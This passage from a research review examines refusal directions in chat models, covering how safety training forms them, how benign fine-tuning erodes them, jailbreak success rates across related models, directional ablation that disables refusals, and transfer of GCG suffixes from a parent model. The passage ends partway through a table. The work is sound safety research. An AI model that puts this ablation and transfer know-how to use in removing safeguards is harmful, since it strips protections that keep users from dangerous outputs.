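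## How refusal training forms the direction, and what later training does to it

If a chat model doesn't get its refusal direction from the base model, the direction has to form during safety training. Two teams could still end up with similar directions if they train on similar refusals. Later training also matters, because many companies start from a chat model that already refuses and fine-tune it for their own tasks.

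### When the direction appears

Labunets tracked the direction through five published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the generation before Olmo 3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimization, an intermediate reinforcement learning checkpoint, and the finished Instruct model. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed a difference in means at every layer, removed it, and counted how many of 60 harmful requests the model still refused.

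The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction changed almost nothing. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every request. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction that pointed almost the same way as the finished model's. But removing the direction had a much larger effect after preference optimization, so the later stages seem to have made refusal depend more on a direction that already existed. Two related models could therefore have nearly the same direction and still differ in how easily an edit disables their refusals.

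The result for OLMo's base model is weaker evidence than it looks, because ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't produce. Adding the direction, which did make the Llama 3.1 base model refuse, would be a better test. Labunets accepts that OLMo's base model may have some other refusal mechanism that this method misses.

### How identical openings produce a single direction

One direction controls much of a model's refusal behavior, even though safety training teaches it to refuse requests on topics as different as bomb-making and fraud. Labunets traces this to the first word of the refusals in the training data.

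At the end of a prompt, the model holds an activation h in its last layer. Every token k in its vocabulary has an output vector w_k, and the dot product w_k·h determines how likely the model is to produce that token next. Suppose the training example is a refusal that starts with token r. The loss on that token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model gives it. The gradient of this loss with respect to h is

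g = Σ p(k) w_k − w_r

Gradient descent pushes h along w_r − Σ p(k) w_k, towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" with the output vector (1, 0) and "Sure" with (0, 1), and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8. The average prediction is (0.2, 0.8), so the push toward "I" is (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8). Any harmful request for which the model makes the same prediction gets exactly this push, whatever its topic. If nearly all the refusals in the data start with "I", the push is in a similar direction for nearly all harmful requests.

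Labunets measures how concentrated such pushes are with the stable rank. For a matrix whose rows are the vectors, this is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It roughly compares the vectors' total size with their size along their strongest direction. A hundred vectors of equal length have a stable rank of 1 if they are identical and 100 if they are all perpendicular to each other.

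The formula becomes very simple for the first tokens themselves. Represent each refusal as a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are just the number of refusals that start with each token, so

stable rank = N / (count of the most common opening) = 1 / max f

where N is the number of refusals and max f is the share that start with the most common token. If 90 of 100 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 100/90, or about 1.1. With four openings used 25 times each, it is 100/25 = 4.

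The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening. If half the refusals in a dataset start with "I" and the other half use 50 different openings, the stable rank is 2, lower than for the dataset with four equally common openings. A developer who wants to spread refusal over more directions therefore has to balance the openings, and adding a few rare ones will hardly help.

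These figures describe the training targets, but the effect on activations also depends on the model's current predictions and on how the gradient passes back through the layers. To test whether the pattern holds for the gradients, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had between one and 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients at every layer examined. The stable rank was also about 2.3 times as high at layer 7, where the refusal direction works well, as at the last layer.

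To check whether refusal training pushes activations along the refusal direction, Labunets then took one very small training step for each prompt, recorded how the activations changed, and undid the step. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards a compliant answer or a random English word moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction at layer 7, which is far above chance in a space of 2,048 dimensions but leaves most of the direction unexplained.

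These steps also started from the finished Instruct model, which is already likely to open with a refusal. Training it to open with any other word should make refusal less likely, which may be why even training on random words pushed against the direction. The experiment shows that further refusal training would strengthen the existing direction, but it is less direct evidence of how the direction first formed.

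If the explanation is right, separate teams could arrive at similar directions because they train the same base model. Their models start with the same output vector for "I", and many safety datasets contain refusals that open with that word. Each team's training would then push harmful requests towards the same vector, even if the base model had no refusal direction. This could partly explain why Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tülu model share so much of their refusal mechanism.

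### Refusals with varied openings

Labunets tested the explanation by fine-tuning the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it would normally answer. The refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, in equal numbers. Labunets trained the model until it refused at least 60% of the questions, then removed the refusal direction. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing the direction eliminated fewer refusals.

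Labunets measured the effect of ablation throughout training in two of the settings. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16. If these rates come from the 40 training questions, the two results differ by only seven questions. In both settings the effect peaked early and then declined, so its size depends on when training stops.

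A second experiment varied the harmful prompts instead of the model. When a group of prompts had more varied refusals in the dataset, its activations had a higher stable rank and ablation increased harmful answers less. But the model's own refusals to these prompts were much less varied than the ones in the dataset, so the greater variety of the prompts themselves could explain the result.

Removing a single direction is also the easiest attack to resist by spreading refusal across several. Labunets did not test removing several directions, which an attacker who can edit the model could do. Still, the experiments support the idea that the wording of refusals influences how concentrated the mechanism becomes. Developers can also deliberately train refusal to use several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions found at different stages of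 such training still worked in the finished models.

### One base model, three training methods

Two teams will usually differ in their training methods as well as in the wording of their refusals. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models by three methods, so their experiment is a rough stand-in for a comparison between separate teams.

Supervised fine-tuning on plain answers and on answers with written reasoning used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions and 4,000 were about safety. ORPO, the preference method, needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set of 11,179 examples for it from safety data. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come partly from the data.

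In all three families, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning training. In Gemma, all three directions moved apart in the early layers and partly came together again in layers 13 to 21. The cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions then fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the supervised and ORPO directions came together in the middle layers, and this convergence was weakest in Llama.

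By the 1 − c² formula, removing one Gemma model's refusal direction from the other model would leave 36% of the refusal signal if the two directions had a cosine of 0.8, and 48% if they had a cosine of 0.72. These models came from one research group and had the same base and overlapping safety data, so the directions of models from separate companies might well be less similar. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the Gemma directions, because directions recomputed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 with one another. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, those cosines were only 0.7 to 0.8, so small differences there could more easily be noise.

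Labunets's account suggests why reasoning training gives the most distinct direction. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen open every answer with a marker that starts the reasoning, whether or not the request is harmful. The first token therefore no longer separates refusing from complying, and the model can choose between them later. A direction measured at the end of the prompt would miss part of that choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's reasoning version often refuses without producing the marker, and its direction is still distinct.

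The three methods also gave very different protection. Nguyen and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which covers seven types of attack, and 250 harmless requests that sound harmful:

| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
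| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

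ORPO gave the best protection in every comparison, but its models refused about a third of the harmless requests. Gemma's reasoning version refused hardly any harmless requests, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked on it. Results vary widely within each family, which matters for predicting a shared weakness. Among Gemma's three descendants, the success rate on WildJailbreak ranges from 3.4% to 44.2%, although they share a base model.

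Some weaknesses depended on the training method, while others persisted across methods. In Llama, role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever after ORPO. The Qwen base model was especially vulnerable to requests written in a simple cipher or with the vowels removed, which succeeded more than 70% of the time. Its trained versions remained susceptible to such encodings, and 18.3% of the requests without vowels succeeded even after ORPO. Each type had only 60 requests, so the exact rates are uncertain. Qwen's persistent weakness seems to be inherited from the base, but it need not involve the refusal direction, because the safety training may not have covered encoded text.

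Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the components that affect refusal most. In Llama, the same attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal after all three methods, with an effect of −0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 after reasoning training and −0.15 after ORPO. The head kept its role while its influence changed, as did the refusal heads in Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna.

They conclude that none of the methods produces all three properties a developer would want: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that doesn't reduce ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. The side effects of an edit depend on the base model. Adding the refusal direction to the supervised Llama model reduced its accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5% to zero, while similar edits hardly changed Gemma's accuracy. The experiments cover only one model size per family, so larger models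 may behave differently.

### What task fine-tuning does to an aligned release

A company that adapts an aligned release usually wants to improve its performance in an area such as mathematics or customer service, and gives little thought to refusal. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how such fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions, none chosen to weaken safety. At several points in training, they recomputed the direction at the last prompt token and compared it with the original at the same layer.

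The direction turned in all three models, fastest during the first of ten passes through the data. In the Llama models the change was larger in deeper layers, while in Qwen it was largest in the middle layers but still strong near the output.

Refusals fell at the same time. Averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Much of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), Llama 2's answers to one set of plain requests went from 1.03 to 2.02, while its answers to a fixed jailbreak template went from 1.01 to 4.29. The original model had resisted that template almost completely, so this weakness came from fine-tuning and was not inherited.

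To test whether the turning of the direction contributes to the loss, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each activation's component along the original direction close to its starting value. A mild penalty throughout training lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 61% to 29%, but Llama 3's only from 71% to 63%. A stronger penalty early in training lowered the rates to 20% and 38%. The direction evidently matters, but the penalty also stops activations from moving towards the compliant end of an unchanged direction, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm comes from the turning itself.

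### How much refusal survives

Estimates of how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal vary widely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions, and the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen2.5 7B reached 9.1% after the same LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

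The full fine-tuning results are probably a poor guide to models in use. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, where guessing would give 25%. A company would be unlikely to release a model with that much damage. The LoRA model trained on 5,000 examples still scored 65.3%, so a developer could easily miss that it had lost much of its resistance to harmful requests. This loss is not inevitable, since *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on ordinary harmless data left refusal largely intact.

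*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a theory of why harmless training damages alignment. Early updates may avoid the weights that safety depends on, but the curvature of the training loss gradually bends later updates towards them. In this theory, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. Guo's LoRA results roughly fit this slow start, with no damage at first and a good deal later. The theory does not fit full fine-tuning, where nearly all the damage happened within the first 100 examples, or the finding that the refusal direction turns fastest in the first pass.

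Much of the refusal mechanism seems to remain even when a model stops refusing. Guo and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the words they would produce. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying words rose earlier and ended higher. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise found that Llama 3 8B still separated harmful from harmless prompts after harmless fine-tuning, while its tendency to comply had grown. This matches earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

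The strongest sign that the mechanism survives is how quickly refusal returns. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. These seem too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues also restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing words by copying in the original model's final-layer activation. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the final layer directly determines the next word, so copying it should restore nearly all of the preference.

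A model can keep a refusal signal after fine-tuning even if its refusal direction rotates. Fine-tuning can strengthen compliance and also change which activations distinguish harmful requests at the end of the prompt. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) found that as they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves rotated. But they trained on ten harmful examples, so their result shows the effect of an attack and may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

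### What two descendants should have in common

Two descendants of one aligned release start with its refusal direction, and later training moves each away from it. If each ends up with a cosine of 0.9 with the original direction, and the two changes are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By the 1 − c² formula, removing the release's direction from either descendant would then leave 19% of the refusal signal, while removing one descendant's direction from the other would leave 34%. An edit computed on the shared parent should therefore transfer better than one computed on a sibling. In practice, the siblings' directions may be more similar than this, because training on helpful answers probably pushes both models towards compliance in similar ways.

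Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.155 between Olmo 3's base and chat directions. If two chat models trained separately from one base each had that cosine with the base's direction and shared nothing else, the same calculation would put their cosine with each other at 0.155 × 0.155, or about 0.02. The cosine between two of Gemma's descendants is far higher, at 0.72 to 0.8. As with Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tülu model, most of what they share must come from something other than the base model's own refusal direction.

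Models fine-tuned from the same aligned model should usually have more similar refusal mechanisms than chat models that separate teams trained from the same base. They can still differ greatly in how often they refuse. If fine-tuning has weakened refusal in one of them, a jailbreak prompt that barely works on the original aligned model should work more easily on the weakened one, but a prompt found on the weakened model may fail on the original.

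The advantage should shrink with heavier fine-tuning, and could also shrink if a company notices the lost refusals and adds its own safety training. That training might revive the inherited mechanism or build a different one. The recovery after only ten examples suggests revival, at least when the repair is small, but comparing the refusal direction before the damage and after the repair would test this more directly.

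## Models from the same pretraining run compared with models from different runs

To test whether models inherit a weakness from their shared base, researchers must compare them with models that had the same safety training but came from other pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues built enough models to make that comparison and to separate the effect of the pretraining run from the effect of its data.

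### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

The base models came from DataDecide, a published collection for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filters. Each recipe has three base models with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens each and differing only in their random seed.

Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, which made 150 chat models. The post-training was supervised fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 data, which includes refusals, followed by preference optimization. The two chat models made from each base model (siblings) saw the same examples in a different order.

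The researchers tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, of which 2,000 came from WildJailbreak. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench, a public test set, and combined 300 harmful requests with 91 human-written jailbreak templates. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and the WildGuard classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. If a model refuses in 5 of its 20 answers, the prompt's success rate on that model is 75%. The correlation between two models' success rates across all the prompts measures whether the same prompts break both.

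Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so even two identical models would not correlate at exactly 1. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the expected correlation between its success rates and a second set from 20 fresh answers per prompt. The researchers estimated it by comparing the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones and adjusting for the smaller samples. The reliabilities were around 0.945 in twelve models from one recipe. The correction raises the siblings' correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 (0.930 / 0.945) and the correlation for models from different runs from 0.767 to 0.811.

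An accidental check suggests that the correction works. The researchers changed how they divided fine-tuning among their processors to save time, and retrained these twelve models with the same seeds. The corrected correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.9999.

### Which prompts succeed

The results for the three kinds of pair were:

| | Siblings | Different runs, same data | Different runs, different data |
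|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation, all prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Corrected correlation, HarmBench, after removing template and request effects | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Prompts reliable on one model that are also reliable on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two templates that reverse | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowers it by only another 0.032. Siblings, or models from the same pretraining run, were the most alike in all 25 recipes. In smaller models, which the researchers trained for one recipe, the gap between siblings and models from different runs was slightly larger, at 0.204 for 150 million parameters and 0.211 for 300 million.

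The small effect of the data may not hold for base models that differ more. Several of the recipes are mixtures or filtered versions of the same sources. Models from the most unusual recipe, which kept only the top 3% of documents under a quality filter, had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from the other recipes. The 150 models had an average correlation of only 0.636 with a released version of OLMo 2 1B, which had nearly the same post-training but a different base.

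Even models from different runs respond similarly to many jailbreak attempts, because some templates work well against almost any model and most models refuse the plainest requests. To remove this general similarity, Chang and colleagues estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty for every model and subtracted both. The remainder measures whether a template works unusually well or badly with a particular request. Its correlation was 0.946 between siblings, compared with 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data. This is the clearest sign that siblings share specific weaknesses as well as the general ones that most models have.

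The data seems to affect how often jailbreaks succeed more than the base model does. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average success rates, compared with 32% for the base model and 19% for the order of post-training examples. These shares are very uncertain, and the base model's share was the largest when a different classifier was used as judge.

The WildGuard classifier counts many refusals as successful jailbreaks. Based on its labels, the average success rate was 52.8%, which falls to 27.8% after correction against human labels. Such errors could inflate the correlation between sibling models, since siblings give very similar answers and the classifier may misjudge both in the same way. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one.

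With human labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for siblings and 0.479 for models from different runs, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). With WildGuard's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203. Siblings are still more alike under human labels, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### What shared ancestry adds for an attacker

Chang and colleagues call a prompt reliable if it succeeds at least nine times in ten. A prompt that is reliable on one model is also reliable on its sibling from the same run 75.0% of the time, and on a model from a different run 60.9% of the time. The published shares imply that about 22% of all prompts are reliable on a typical model, so a prompt that is reliable on one model is nearly three times as likely as an average prompt to be reliable on a model from a different run.

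Part of the siblings' 25% shortfall comes from prompts close to the cut-off, which can land on either side of it by chance. A prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time on one sibling and at most 10% of the time on the other in only one of 240,825 comparisons. For models from different runs on the same data, this happened in about two in every thousand comparisons.

Shared ancestry matters least for the strongest prompts. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded 99.4% as often on another model from the same pretraining run, 93.1% as often on a model from a different run, and 91.9% as often on a model from a different run that also used different data.

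Attack rankings are much more specific to one run. The template that works best on one model also works best on its sibling in 67% of pairs, but the same is true in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Each template has only 5 to 24 prompts, so noise accounts for some of the changes in ranking. But even when one template leads another by more than 20 percentage points on one model, the order reverses in 8.9% of pairs from different runs and in only 0.05% of sibling pairs. Testing one model is therefore a good way to learn which attacks work best on its siblings, but a poor guide to a model from a new run.

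The pattern of weaknesses can also identify a model's base. The researchers compared each model's success rates with those of one model from every run, and the closest match came from the same run in all 75 cases. With just 50 random prompts, the method found the right run 98% of the time. It identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases. Someone who can query a private model might therefore be able to identify its public base, at least if its post-training is nearly identical to that of a known model.

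### Repeating a run from its own seed

Sibling models might agree because their base model started from particular random weights or saw its training text in a particular order. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with exactly the same initial weights and data order.

The chat models built on these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another and with those built on the original. This is only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds with this recipe, and far below the 0.985 for siblings. The correlation was also 0.822 for further runs that shared only the initial weights and 0.822 for those that shared only the data order, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

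Two training runs with the same seed diverge because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes how the results are rounded. In test runs, the weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of a full repeat, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

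Models from the same pretraining run therefore share a particular set of trained weights, which a developer can't recreate by repeating the same recipe. This supports the idea that weaknesses pass from a base model to the models built on it. It also means a company could change many of its model's specific weaknesses by pretraining again on the same data, although this is expensive and would leave the strongest attacks working.

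Base models can also share most of a pretraining run and differ only at the end. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B. They trained each copy on a different data source for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training up to that point. They then applied the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization to all six.

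After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained last on safety text refused no more often than the copy trained last on web text. Ordinary preference optimization then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The safety text had this protective effect only when it came last, and the effect almost vanished when the extra text was a much smaller fraction of the earlier training. Two base models can therefore seem equally safe after the same fine-tuning but lose different amounts of refusal in later training. Lu and colleagues measured how often the models refused, so it is unclear whether the copies also failed on different prompts.

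### Refusal directions within and across runs

Chang and colleagues also compared refusal directions in twelve chat models, four from each of three base models trained on the same data. At the same layer and token position, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between models that shared a base. Between models with different bases, the average was −0.021, and no pair exceeded 0.046 in absolute value.

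Models from different runs may refuse in the same way despite the near-zero cosine between their refusal directions, because separate runs don't share axes. Suppose one model represents refusal along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), and the second model's activations are the first's turned by 90 degrees. The models work in the same way, but their refusal directions have a cosine of 0 until the first is turned by the same 90 degrees to match the second.

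*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine pretraining runs of Pythia-70m, a very small language model. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations less accurately than guessing their average would. With a single rotation fitted to the two runs' activations, the autoencoder worked nearly as well on the other run as on its own.

To find out whether this also holds for refusal, Chang and colleagues removed directions from the twelve chat models and counted how often the models complied with plain harmful requests. Removing a model's own direction raised the average compliance rate from 26% to 94%. They compared borrowed directions with this result:

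relative rise = (compliance after removing the borrowed direction − compliance before) / (compliance after removing the model's own direction − compliance before)

Removing one model's own refusal direction raised its compliance from 23% to 95%. Removing a direction taken from another model raised it to about 80%, a relative rise of 0.787, meaning 78.7% of the increase produced by removing the model's own direction.

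| Direction removed | Average relative rise | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| From a sibling | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| From another run, unchanged | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From another run, after rotation | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From another run, after a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

A refusal direction taken from one model removes refusal in another model from the same pretraining run as fully as that model's own direction does, as expected if both inherited the direction from their shared base. If the direction comes from a different run, it has no effect until the researchers rotate it, after which it mostly works.

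They recorded both models' activations at the same tokens of the same 512 instructions and computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, had used the same approach between models with different architectures. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't construct a refusal direction from unrelated parts. The control with mismatched prompts shows that an arbitrary rotation is not enough.

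The rotation's success depends partly on the chat template. About half of the tokens used to fit it belong to the template, which is the same for every prompt. Without these tokens, the rotated direction's cosine with the directions of one base model's descendants fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. For those models, the rotation aligns the two runs well at the template tokens, where refusal directions are usually found, but perhaps not elsewhere.

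McCann reports that steering vectors moved between runs without rotation had the opposite of their usual effect. Chang and colleagues did not see this reversal, but they removed directions, whereas McCann added vectors, and removing a direction has the same effect as removing its opposite.

The results without rotation fit the 1 − c² formula well. At the siblings' cosine of 0.947, removing one model's direction should leave 10% of the other's refusal signal. At a cosine of −0.021, it should leave more than 99.9%. The match for siblings is only approximate because the researchers measured that cosine at one fixed site but removed directions taken from the site the selection procedure chose in each model. For four siblings from one base model, the chosen sites covered two layers and three token positions.

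The formula fits the rotated directions poorly. In three models, the rotated direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest of the model's own candidate directions. Removing it should therefore have left 75% of the signal, but the relative rises were 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, the cosine was above 0.9, so the formula predicts larger rises than in the first three, but they were only 0.59 to 0.79.

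Chang and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect explains the first group, where removing a partly matching direction is enough to stop nearly all refusals. A ceiling effect can't explain the second group, because removing those models' own directions worked much better than removing the borrowed one. The borrowed direction may have closely matched a candidate direction that does little to control refusal.

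Models from different pretraining runs seem to develop largely equivalent refusal directions when they share the same data and safety training, but they still differ considerably in which jailbreak prompts work on them. Two models can therefore share a refusal mechanism, even one that the same edit can disable, without being vulnerable to the same jailbreak prompts.

### How much of the difference passes through the refusal direction

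Two models with equivalent refusal directions can break on different prompts if a given prompt activates the direction strongly in one and weakly in the other. Chang and colleagues tested this by measuring each prompt's activation along each model's own refusal direction, which they call its projection. For two models A and B, with projections p and success rates v, they computed a link across all the jailbreak prompts:

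link = −correlation(p_A − p_B, v_A − v_B)

The researchers compared 72 pairs of models, covering 24 recipes. The two models in each pair came from different runs on the same data. After correcting for noise, the researchers found a positive correlation between differences in refusal signal and differences in resistance, meaning that the model with the stronger refusal signal on a prompt was usually the one that resisted it. The correlation was 0.306 at layer 11 and the second-to-last token of the prompt, and 0.575 at layer 13 and the last token. Squaring these values suggests that the refusal direction accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the resistance differences at the earlier site and 33% at the later one.

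The researchers chose the later site by searching other models, before measuring these 72 pairs, so the higher figure is not just the best of many attempts. But these models have only 16 layers, and layer 13 is later than the usual selection procedure allows, so a projection there might only reflect the word the model is about to produce. To check, the researchers converted the activation at that site directly into word predictions and measured how strongly it favored refusal words. This score's correlation was only 0.349, and controlling for it lowered the projection's correlation from 0.575 to 0.528.

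They also tried to test whether the link was specific to refusal by computing a harmfulness direction at the last token of each request, the position that Zhao and colleagues recommend. This direction was a poor control because it mostly measured how a request ended. Of the harmful requests used to compute it, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, and in 71 of the 75 runs, the final token alone explained almost all the variation in projections on it. Its link was at most 0.14 in either direction, but because of this flaw, the low value doesn't rule out a role for harmfulness. The flaw also suggests that anyone computing a direction at that token should match the endings of the two sets of requests.

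The strongest evidence that the refusal direction affects jailbreak success comes from changing how strongly activations project onto it. Adding the direction to one model's activations at layer 13 gradually lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate, and subtracting it raised the rate. The rate ranged from 74% with the largest subtraction to 21% with the largest addition.

The researchers then took two models from different runs and, on every prompt, set the first model's projection to the value it had in the second, after putting both on the same scale. They moved only this one number per prompt, and added it along the first model's own direction. If the refusal direction carries the difference between the runs, the edited model should break on more of the same prompts as the second model. They measured this as a share of the gap between models from different runs and siblings:

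closure = (correlation after the edit − correlation before) / (correlation between siblings − correlation before)

For example, if a transfer raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.90, and siblings correlate at 0.984, it closes 0.08 / 0.164, or 49%, of the gap. The average over 12 such transfers was also 49%. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike than before, and using layer 11 instead closed only 3% of the gap.

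About half of the difference between runs therefore passes through a single direction late in the network. The experiment does not show where the difference starts, since layer 13 could be collecting the results of many differences in earlier layers. The other half might involve other refusal directions, or changes that occur while the model writes its answer. An attempt to forecast each run's specific weaknesses from its base model, before any post-training, fell short of the researchers' accuracy target.

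### Siblings with different safety data

The siblings so far differed only in the order of their post-training examples, whereas two companies that start from one base model usually choose their own safety data. Chang and colleagues tested a milder version of this with three base models from one recipe. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, and left the other 755,338 examples and the preference optimization unchanged. The corrected correlations were:

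| Pretraining run | Safety data | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different | Same | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same | Different | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different | Different | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The first two rows are for models trained on the original safety data. The pattern was similar among models trained on the replacement data, with a correlation of 0.966 for siblings and 0.788 for models from different runs.

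The researchers had predicted that models sharing a pretraining run would correlate above 0.811 even with different safety data. The correlation was 0.558, so changing the safety data altered the pattern of weaknesses more than changing the pretraining run did. The replacement data also made the models more resistant overall, lowering WildGuard's average success rate from 49% to 25%.

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from WildJailbreak. The original safety data included almost 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples and the replacement had none, so only one of the two groups was trained on prompts of that kind. On HarmBench's prompts, models that shared a run but not their safety data had a correlation of 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for models that shared their safety data but not a run. The effect of a common base model therefore depends on whether either team has trained against the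 attack. For attacks that neither team has trained against, the HarmBench figures are probably the better guide.

When the safety data differed, sharing a base model still raised the correlation by 0.088 over all the prompts and by 0.137 on HarmBench. The pattern of weaknesses also still identified the right run for all 12 models tested, but by a small margin. The average correlation was 0.530 with the right run and 0.501 with the closest wrong one, and with 50 random prompts the method succeeded only 14% of the time. Identifying a private model's base this way would be much harder than one would expect from the earlier figure of 98%.

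Separate companies would usually also differ in their preference optimization and the rest of their training data, so their models might have less in common than these did. The models compared here are also small, and nobody has repeated the comparison at the sizes companies use. Models fine-tuned from the same aligned release also share its safety training, so only their later fine-tuning can make their weaknesses differ.

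## Whether jailbreak prompts carry over to descendants and to unrelated models

Chang and colleagues tried the same fixed set of jailbreak prompts on every model. An attacker targeting a private model is more likely to search for new prompts on that model's public parent. To measure how much ancestry contributes to the transfer, researchers also need to try prompts found on unrelated models.

### Prompts found on the parent

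Tan and colleagues ran this attack on eight aligned releases with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each release on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Using only the original release, they searched with GCG for adversarial suffixes for 100 harmful requests, then tried the resulting prompts on its five descendants. For comparison, they ran GCG directly on each descendant, which requires full access to it. They also tested suffixes found jointly on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, two chat models built on Llama 2 7B.

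The success rates, averaged over each release's five descendants, were:

| Descendants of | GCG run on the descendant | GCG run on its own release | GCG run on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
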